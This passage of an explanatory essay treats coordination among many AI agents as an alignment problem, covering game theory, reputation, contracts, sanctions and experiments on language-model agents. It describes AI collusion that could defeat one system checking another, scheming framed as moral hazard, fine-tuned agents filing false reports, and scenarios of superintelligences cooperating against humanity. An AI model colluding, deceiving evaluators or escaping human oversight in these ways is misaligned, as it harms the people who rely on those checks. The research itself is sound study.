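# Coordination among many advanced AI systems as an alignment problem

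## What coordination is and how it differs from alignment

Coordination is acting together when the result for each party depends on what the others do. People coordinate, with varying success, through conventions, contracts, reputation, law and hierarchy. Alignment is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what the person or organization it works for wants. Most alignment research has been about one AI system and one user. But people increasingly give work to partly independent AI systems, which have to deal with each other. This raises the questions of whether human methods of coordination would work among these systems, and whether making them work would amount to aligning the systems with people.

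AI agents can each be aligned with their own users and still fail to coordinate. Suppose four colleagues share a monthly computing budget of $1,000. Each has an AI agent with access to the account and tells it to finish her analysis as well and as quickly as it can. $250 would be enough for each analysis. But an agent that waits may find the account empty, so all four start the largest runs they can on the first morning. By noon the money is gone and all four analyses are half-finished. No agent malfunctioned, and a colleague who checked her own agent's log would find that it did what she asked.

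Each AI system in this story is an agent, which chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Each colleague is a principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, uses both words this way. *Alignment is not enough* calls an AI aligned if people can get it to do what they want and it does not pursue things that practically nobody would want, such as gathering power so that its makers cannot turn it off. The agents are aligned in this modest sense. Some writers also require an aligned AI to act in the interests of humanity as a whole. By that definition the four agents are not aligned, and coordination is part of alignment. The modest sense is more useful here because it leaves open how alignment and coordination are related.

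In a coordination problem, the result for each agent depends on what the others do, and separate choices can leave all of them worse off than a joint plan would. The philosopher David Lewis, who brought the term into philosophy in 1969, used it more narrowly, for situations that offer several ways of acting together to mutual benefit. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Equilibria therefore tend to last, but they are not necessarily good. For example, four agents racing to empty an account may well be in equilibrium.

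### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, represents them as small tables. In the tables below, one agent picks a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff, then the column agent's, and higher is better.

The simplest coordination problem is choosing which side of the road to drive on, an example that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses to introduce Lewis's theory. Two drivers each get a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

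| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left-left and right-right are both equilibria, and nothing in the table favours either. Neither driver could gain by cheating, so they need only a shared expectation about which side to use. Lewis thought of a convention as such an expectation that has become self-sustaining, as when Americans drive on the right because other Americans do. In his definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), everyone conforms to the rule, expects the others to, and wants general conformity so long as nearly all conform, though a different rule would have served as well. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

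If the agents can talk, the problem almost disappears. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. The leader has no reason to lie about its plan, so the others have no reason not to follow it.

The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, is harder. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997):

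| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are again two equilibria, but now both hunters prefer the same one, in which they hunt the stag together. Hunting the stag is risky, however. A hunter who thinks her partner will go for the stag with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is better only if *p* is above three quarters. If she has no idea what her partner will do and treats the two options as equally likely, she can expect only 2 from the stag and should choose the hare. If her partner reasons the same way, they each get 3 when they could have had 4.

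In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms describes the difficulty as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, which raises a question of trust. A good result requires assurance, meaning some reason to believe the other hunter will do its part. Sometimes assurance is easy to get. If one hunter visibly sets off after the stag, the other does best by joining in, and because the first hunter can foresee this, it runs no risk by setting off.

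Assurance does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early experiment with the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a favorable deal for confessing against the other. Cooperating means staying silent, and defecting means confessing.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
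|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for the column agent, so both end up with 1 when they could each have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Even an agent certain that the other will cooperate still gains 2 more by defecting. Moving in turn doesn't help either, because the second agent does best by defecting even after seeing the first cooperate. The first agent can predict this, so it defects too.

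A good result therefore requires different incentives. Suppose an outside authority fines every defector a little more than 2. Defecting against a cooperator then pays less than 3 and mutual defection pays less than 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the fine is instead 3 but falls only on an agent that defects against a cooperator, the payoff of 5 drops to 2 while mutual defection still pays 1. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but each agent still needs assurance that the other will cooperate. Contracts and the prospect of meeting again can also change the payoff from defecting.

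The prisoner's dilemma can arise between unselfish agents, though people often tell it as a story about selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may do worse by those goals than if they had not pursued them rationally. For example, two agents working for charities that are each devoted to curing a different disease can face a prisoner's dilemma over a shared pool of grant money. This matters for AI agents, which may have no interests of their own at stake and simply be doing a job for someone.

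### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of AI groups by whether cooperation is desirable in the setting and how closely the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination is failure to act together despite shared goals. To demonstrate it, researchers gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, extra training on different driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, which the researchers took to be the Indian practice. A separate vision model described road scenes to both, and each then chose an action. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still block an emergency vehicle. Because the researchers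 built in the conflict, the failure rate is not an estimate of how often agents would clash in ordinary use.

Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, so overfishing a lake counts as conflict, as does war. Their example is a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models had to share fish stocks, pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. All of those models are now far behind the best, so this result is weak evidence about current systems.

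Better models will not necessarily solve all of these problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, with exceptions such as decisions that leave no time to talk. They are less hopeful about conflict, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the desired outcome and a more capable agent may just pursue its objective more effectively.

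The same worry applies to collusion, which is cooperation among agents that harms others or that their principals do not want. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues that found adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across non-monopoly markets. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, although they infer it from the margins and not from any record of an agreement.

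Coordination can be bad for everyone outside the group. Two sellers who collude to keep their prices high have solved their own prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. Some proposals for making AI safe depend on AI systems failing to cooperate. For instance, if one system is supposed to check another's work, collusion between the two would defeat the check.

### Why perfectly aligned agents can still face a prisoner's dilemma

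The shared budget differs from the usual alignment problem in how many humans and AI systems are involved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) names the possible arrangements, with the number of humans first. In single/single delegation, one person hands a task to one AI system. In multi/multi delegation, many people delegate to many AI systems. The mixed cases are single/multi and multi/single. An institution can count as a single human stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

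Multi/multi delegation already happens on a small scale. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. It promised that the employees would actually exchange the goods. Critch and Krueger expect the use of powerful systems to move toward multi/multi delegation without deliberate effort, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce its capabilities.

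The shared budget can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma between just two of the colleagues, Ana and Ben, with payoffs that measure how well each one's own analysis turns out. Cooperating means spending moderately, and defecting means starting the biggest possible run at once. We also assume that single/single alignment is perfect, so each agent ranks the outcomes exactly as its principal does.

The agents' table is then identical to the principals' table. Whatever Ben's agent does, Ana's agent helps her analysis more by grabbing the money than by holding back, and the same is true for Ben's agent. Both grab, and both principals get 1. Ana and Ben would each much rather have had 3, but neither agent could bring that about by its own choice. More alignment of this kind cannot help, because it only copies the principal's payoffs to the agent, and those payoffs create the dilemma. Hammond and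 colleagues make the general point that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

The argument depends on what Ana and Ben want. If they care about each other's work as much as their own, each values an outcome at the sum of the two payoffs: 6 if both agents hold back, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, so perfectly aligned agents would hold back. The argument also assumes that the agents can only spend or hold back. A capable agent might see the trap and offer the other agent a binding split, or ask its principal what to do.

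People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view, in which people with reliable single/single systems would coordinate their use by ordinary, non-technical means. States did something comparable when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after the discovery that CFCs damage the ozone layer. In the pessimistic view, interactions among many systems could outpace the institutions meant to manage them, as happened briefly in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing parties were using trading algorithms. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right, but they argue for preparing in either case.

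Richard Ngo was more sceptical in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, writing that he had seen little compelling explanation of why interactions between many aligned AIs might be catastrophic. One commenter on his post argued that problems among many systems are a reason for people in AI governance to pay attention, but not for technical alignment research to look beyond single systems. Ngo disagreed, replying that someone may be confident that one AI system is not working against her without being confident about a thousand copies of it working together. They disagree partly about the meaning of "alignment", but Ngo's reply also raises a factual question, because what is true of one copy may not be true of a thousand.

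### Four positions

The separation also runs the other way. Agents whose goals no human shares could still keep agreements and check up on each other, and they might be very good at it. That leaves room for quite different views of how coordination and alignment are related. Four of them matter most here:

- Human methods of coordination carry over, so that reasonably well-aligned AI agents would face much the same problems as people and could use much the same remedies.
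- Advanced AIs will coordinate by means closed to people, for example by proving to each other what code they are running.
- A method must solve simple cases first, and there is little point in relying on one for many AI systems and many principals if it cannot yet handle one of each.
- Solving coordination leaves alignment unsolved, because, as *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues, incentives, verification and security do not tell anyone how to shape what a new mind wants or how to oversee a mind more capable than one's own.

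A person can hold more than one of these views. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* accepts that AI agents may build coordination tools that humans cannot use, and that some results of this work may help alignment research. But it argues that better coordination will not by itself force AI systems to solve the open problems of alignment.

The disagreements are largely about whether the good conduct of one agent carries over to a group. If it does, work on single systems already addresses most of the problem; otherwise, a group needs its own safeguards. The number of agents also matters, since an arrangement that holds among a few parties may not hold among thousands. Their origin matters because copies of one model might easily predict and trust each other, which would help them cooperate in a stag hunt but also help them collude. Differences in ability matter too. Contracts and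 reputation work tolerably well among parties who can check on one another, but it is much less clear how much they would help a weaker party dealing with a far more capable one.

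## The view that human methods of coordination carry over

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated this view in a reply to Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*. Critch had described futures in which competition among AI-run firms leaves people with less and less control over the economy. Christiano answered that reasonably aligned AI systems face coordination problems very similar to those people face. He therefore thought it generally more valuable to improve coordination among existing people and institutions than to study, for example, how groups of AI systems learn together.

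Christiano also thought that good single/single alignment would prevent most of what goes wrong in Critch's stories. In one of them, shareholders can no longer collect profits from firms they nominally own, so the AI systems running those firms are already failing the people they work for. Critch partly disagreed. He expected firms to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to strengthen their competitive position, and he thought many such systems could still race to the bottom on safety.

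Coordination among AI systems may still be hard. People often fail to coordinate, and Christiano acknowledged that AI could make cooperation harder, for instance through capability gaps or unusual features of artificial minds.

The best argument for the view starts from the payoff tables, which are the same whether the players are people or machines. If Ana's agent ranks outcomes exactly as she does, it shares her reason to grab the shared computing budget and any reason she has to hold back. If her employer charged her for overspending, the agent would take the charge into account just as she would. Any contract, fine or threat to her reputation that works on Ana should also work on her agent.

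AI agents might use these methods even more than people do, because they could cheaply negotiate and check thousands of contracts too small to justify a lawyer's fee. A company's board could oversee an AI chief executive, which could sign contracts with other companies' AI systems. Today's institutions would remain, with AI systems doing many of the jobs.

### Repeated play and reputation

People often keep their word because they expect to meet again. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much those future meetings must matter to them for this to work. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5 in the example above), R the payoff from mutual cooperation (3), and P the payoff from mutual defection (1).

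Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one. A payoff n rounds ahead then counts δⁿ times as much as the same payoff now. Suppose also that both agents follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect forever.

An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

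T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the weight on the future must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. If the chance of another round is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. If it is only 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25. Waiting to defect later doesn't help, because every round presents the same choice. The threat is also credible, since an agent facing permanent defection can do no better than defect too.

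Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that the agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, because neither could be punished later. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even with an unknown end, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, so a high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

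Grim trigger is also unforgiving, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, a gentler strategy called tit-for-tat did particularly well. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Reputation extends this logic to strangers. If every future partner can see an agent's record and refuses to cooperate with a known defector, the agent has the same incentive to cooperate as before, because it doesn't matter who punishes a defector. But partners then need to distinguish agents that defected to cheat from agents that defected to punish a cheat. Otherwise agents get bad records for enforcing the rule.

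This arrangement fails if agents can change their names. An agent that takes a new name after each defection looks like a newcomer to every partner. If partners cooperate with newcomers, it earns 5 in every round while honest agents earn 3, so honesty is the worse strategy at every value of δ.

### Contracts when effort is hidden

Repeated play works when agents can see each other's acts. In much delegated work, though, whoever hired an agent can't tell whether a poor result came from laziness or bad luck. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that principal-agent theory also applies to groups of AI agents.

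A supervisor model might divide a task among other models and combine their results. Each of those models would see material that the supervisor doesn't, and its goals may differ from the supervisor's. The supervisor could try to read every document, tool call and line of reasoning, but then there would be little point in delegating. Even the written reasoning may not reflect what produced a decision.

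A contract can help without any of this reading. Suppose effort costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, and the principal sees only whether the task succeeded. Under a fixed wage, effort simply leaves the agent 2 worse off, so it makes none. Now suppose the principal pays a bonus *b* for success. The agent expects 0.9*b* − 2 if it makes the effort and 0.5*b* if it doesn't. Effort is at least as good when

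0.9*b* − 2 ≥ 0.5*b*, so 0.4*b* ≥ 2, so *b* ≥ 5.

More generally, the bonus must be at least the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success.

A principal who can't see an agent's effort has to pay more for it. She pays the bonus of 5 nine times out of ten, or 4.5 on average, for effort that costs the agent only 2. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so if she could see it and pay for it directly, it would be worth buying whenever success was worth more than 5 to her. With the bonus, success has to be worth more than 11.25. When it is worth between 5 and 11.25, she won't offer the bonus and the agent won't make the effort, even though the effort would be worth more than it costs.

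The agent could fix this by paying 2.5 up front for the job. It would then expect 4.5 − 2 − 2.5 = 0, the same as from turning the job down, and the principal's net cost would fall to 2. But that requires the agent, or someone backing it, to have money.

Better checks also make the contract cheaper. If a test passes careful work 90% of the time and careless work only 10% of the time, a bonus of 2/0.8 = 2.5 is enough. Tasks differ greatly in how well anyone can check them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts mathematical proofs, which can be checked automatically, with open-ended research, which calls for a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

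Rauba and colleagues also apply the theory to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its principal doesn't share. A deployed system that quietly works against its principal resembles an employee who shirks. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and bonuses and monitoring address it. A system that behaves well only until people trust it resembles a used car whose defects only the seller knows about. This problem is called adverse selection, and it calls for screening before the deal or a costly signal of quality, such as a warranty.

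One objection is that the theory assumes that agents rationally maximize their payoffs, which even people often don't do. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train AI agents to optimize objectives, so the assumption may fit these agents better than it fits people. But a bonus only motivates an agent that wants it. If the agent is loyal to a firm that will collect the bonus, the same calculation applies. If it is scheming for something that nobody has identified, the principal doesn't know what to offer. The economic argument is therefore most convincing for agents that are aligned with somebody, as Christiano's claim requires.

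Agents that are loyal to someone else may become common. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although experiments have shown models deceiving evaluators. They expect the problem to change completely once agents act for many people, organizations and other agents whose objectives are unknown.

### Rules with sanctions

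Bargaining over separate contracts is awkward when many parties use the same lake or pasture. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed such resources for generations, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that users had often made and enforced their own rules, despite the common assumption that a shared resource needs either private owners or state control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money.

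The arrangements that lasted had several features in common. The rules made clear who could use the resource and suited local conditions. Most users could take part in changing the rules. Monitors were users or answered to users, and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. Users had cheap ways to settle disputes, and governments left them free to organize. Large systems had smaller ones nested inside them.

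A penalty deters a purely self-interested user if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least the gain from cheating. If overfishing brings in an extra 2 and monitors catch half of all offenders, the penalty must be at least 4. Yet first offenders in these communities often received only light penalties. Ostrom explained this by saying that many people will follow a rule as long as they believe most others do too, as in a stag hunt. Monitoring gives them that assurance, and a light penalty reminds an offender that someone is watching.

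Enforcing rules is a burden, so everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, call this a second-order dilemma. Törbel's official had a reason to enforce the rules because he kept half of the fines.

### What an agent that can be copied, reset or renamed is missing

Human methods of coordination depend on participants who can't easily change identity and have some money or reputation to lose. Most people fit this description, but an AI agent may run for ten minutes and leave behind no identity or assets.

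| | Repeated play and reputation | Bonus contract | Rules with sanctions | Does an AI agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting identity** | Needed | Needed until payment | Needed | Not by default, since a new name costs almost nothing |
| **Memory** | Needed by its partners | Not needed | Needed for penalties that rise | Only if someone stores it, since a reset erases the rest |
| **Something to lose** | Future dealings | The bonus | Money, access or standing | Usually only through its principal |
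| **Observable acts** | Past moves | Results only | Conduct under the rules | Often more than a person has, if someone keeps records |
| **An enforcer** | Not needed | Someone who makes the principal pay | Someone who applies penalties | Has to come from outside, as it often does for people |

Defenders of the view can reply that people could build whatever is missing. A platform could require each agent to carry an identifier linked to a registered owner. The owner would keep the same record even if the agent were renamed. All the owner's copies could share that record, so that cheating by one would count against the rest. The owner might still hide behind a shell company, but courts and banks already deal with that problem among people.

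Deposits can sustain cooperation even among agents that will never meet again. Suppose every new name requires a deposit, which an agent loses if it defects against a cooperator. An agent that defects and renames itself then earns 5 minus the deposit in each round, compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperating earns more whenever the deposit exceeds 2. However, someone trustworthy has to hold the deposits and decide who defected, and a large deposit would keep out honest newcomers with little money.

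A reputation system can deter an AI agent that doesn't remember its own past, as long as the agent foresees that others will look up what it does today. Logs can take the place of memory, and they can be more complete than human gossip, although a record of what an agent did doesn't necessarily show why.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol that adapts Ostrom's graduated sanctions to knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together. Because some agents keep no memory and have little social standing to lose, the protocol doesn't rely on deterrence alone. Agents and their operators can look up the rules and the current sanctions. Suspending an agent's privileges limits the damage it can do, even if the threat of suspension didn't deter it. At higher levels of sanction, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, address the fault and restart it, a more direct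 way to correct an offender than human institutions usually have.

These replies depend heavily on the principal. A fine on Ana deters her agent only if the agent cares what happens to her after the task is done, and an agent told only to finish one analysis quickly may not. "Reasonably aligned" is therefore a demanding condition, since the agent has to care about its principal's money and reputation as well as the task. If it doesn't, penalties can still give Ana a reason to choose a better agent or write better instructions, but they will work more slowly.

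### Experiments with reputation and contracts

Much of the experimental work builds on GovSim, a resource-sharing simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a design in which five agents running on the same model privately choose how much to harvest each month and can then talk freely. The agents could make promises, but the original design had no contracts or formal penalties, which more recent experiments add.

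Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximize its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, with every combination of models and more than 50,000 decisions in all. In one condition they played each game once. In the others, the researchers added one of four methods:

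- Repetition kept the same players together, with a 0.8 chance of another round.
- Reputation gave players new partners each round and showed them the partners' past moves.
- Mediation let players hand their decision to a third party whose plan was public, such as cooperating only if everyone delegated.
- Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models wrote the proposals for mediation and contracts themselves, then voted on them. The table shows the average result on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

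| Method | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the formula again requires a weight on the future of at least 0.5. The actual weight was 0.8. They also proved that each method can in theory sustain full cooperation, so the shortfall came from how the models played. Under the reputation method, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which removed much of the reason to earn a good reputation.

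Contracts produced the largest total gain, but the models shared it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice to models that defected. A principal whose agent signs generous contracts might prefer less cooperation.

The researchers then simulated a population in which the models that scored better became more common. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to between 99% and 100%. Without any of these methods, it fell from 7% to 2%. This is good evidence for the view, because competition among agents with selfish instructions increased cooperation when one of the methods was available and reduced it when none was. But the experiment met every prerequisite in the table. No agent could change its name or break a contract,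 so the results show how models respond to these methods when the supporting institutions already work.

Reputation did far better in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above (5, 3, 1 and 0). After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It could also pass on gossip and decide whether to deal with that partner again. In the last five rounds, the agents cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 9% without a reputation system.

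Ren and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Cooperation stayed at 90% without gossip but fell to 46% when agents could gossip but not form reputations. The full system raised participation in a simulated energy-saving programme from 19% to 85%.

Partner choice may explain much of the difference from Tewolde and colleagues' results, since an agent with a bad reputation could lose its partners. The prompts may have helped too. The researchers gave some agents prosocial personalities and repeatedly asked all of them to assess themselves and others, which could encourage good behavior even without the threat of exclusion.

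*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) observes that most shared-resource simulations tie explicit rewards to the agents' actions. People often cooperate without knowing all the payoffs or everyone involved, relying instead on rules of thumb, conversation and punishment. An agent that calculates well from a table of payoffs may do worse without one.

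### Experiments with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and joined one of the groups. Contributions to a group's common pool grew by 60%, and its members then shared the pool equally. Members of the group with sanctions could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

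Most of the ordinary language models chose sanctions and contributed heavily. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 in an earlier experiment with people. But the people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning mostly contributed less, with o1-mini averaging 5.4 tokens.

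These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and that contrast has since faded. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected in one-off games with or without reasoning. The design also shuffled the agents' names every round, so agents could punish a bad contribution but could not track an offender's record across rounds.

A single bad participant can ruin a group that relies on goodwill. In the fishery experiments in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider drove the fish stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure generally failed to prevent it. Letting the agents vote to return an offender's catch to the lake immediately improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return of the fish worked less well.

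Returning the catch repairs the damage and also removes the gain from cheating. Similarly, in research on people, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues argue in *Learning from regulatory failure* that a principle of restorative justice, which they take from Ostrom, helps inexperienced groups build wiser enforcement systems. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it, but the formal rule did not depend on whether an offender would listen.

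However, enforcement creates new opportunities for cheating. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Half of the agents had extra training on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused agent.

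The badly trained agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. But in the lake setting, even the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that overfishing hurts everyone who fishes, so a selfish agent has good reason to report the real offenders. Self-interest can thus produce honest monitoring when the monitors depend on the resource, as in many of Ostrom's communities.

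Ye and Steinhardt's most robust remedy gives each reporter a reliability score, which determines how much its reports count. The score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is the number of reports that a checking model has upheld, *f* is the number it has rejected, and *k* sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. If *k* is 3, a single upheld report raises the score to 3/4, while a single false one lowers it to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. The checking model investigates only when the scores of an agent's accusers add up to at least 2/3, so a known liar can't start an investigation alone.

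The researchers compared five designs across twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and the escalating score came first or second in eleven. A harsher design, which removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, did best in some tests where agents were prompted to abuse the reporting system. But in one chatbot test it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes too. Ostrom's graduated penalties allow for such mistakes. People also face false accusations, and they likewise learn to discount a witness who has lied before.

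In all of these experiments, the researchers designed the enforcement system. Many of the communities Ostrom studied wrote their own rules, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do the same. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round to survive. They could propose laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect and stayed in force if a majority approved. A law could limit catches, fine offenders, redistribute savings or remove a member. Eight models each played five runs with lawmaking and five without in each version of the game.

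Fish left in the lake doubled each round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents could safely take 50 a round and needed only 35. In this version, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without starvation in 30 of 40 runs (75%), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) for groups that could not. The difference is only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

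In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56, which allowed a catch of just 28. Lawmaking made almost no difference, with success in 2.5% of runs with it and none without it. A common fund of 100 units at the start raised success to 27.5%. The agents still had to pass laws to share it out, and in 10 of the 40 runs they kept all five members alive.

Without the fund, the rest of the agents could survive only if some left. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, but they approved only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named who would go. Rehm then took one law from a game and changed only a few details. The agents voted for it 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round. Most of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had noticed it. Anyone who lets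 AI agents write their own rules will therefore have to decide how to present each proposal, as well as who gets to vote on it.

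## The view that advanced AIs will coordinate by means closed to people

Fines and reputations are useful because they give people a reason to keep their promises when others can't check whether they intend to. On a second view, sufficiently advanced AIs could check each other's intentions, so they would have little use for human institutions among themselves.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, wrote that he expects AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging into a single agent with combined goals. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property.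 Hanson argued that if robots used the same laws to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings. He therefore wanted today's legal institutions to last once such robots exist. Dai objected that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagines twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) with different goals, sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium is for the AIs to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, partly because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

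### Merging

Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. They are about to fight over two factories. The northern one can make 60 tons of paperclips a day or 30 tons of staples, and the southern one can make 30 tons of paperclips or 60 tons of staples. Each AI has an even chance of winning both factories, but the fighting would destroy a third of their capacity. The winner would therefore make 60 tons of its product a day instead of 90, and the loser would get nothing, so each AI can expect an average of 30 tons a day.

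Instead of fighting, they could build a third AI and give it both factories. Its goal would be to maximize

*w* × (tons of paperclips) + (1 − *w*) × (tons of staples),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. If *w* is 0.5, the successor makes paperclips in the north and staples in the south. Each of the original AIs gets 60 tons of what it wants, twice what it could expect from the fight. Half of that improvement comes from avoiding the damage, and the other half from putting each factory to its best use.

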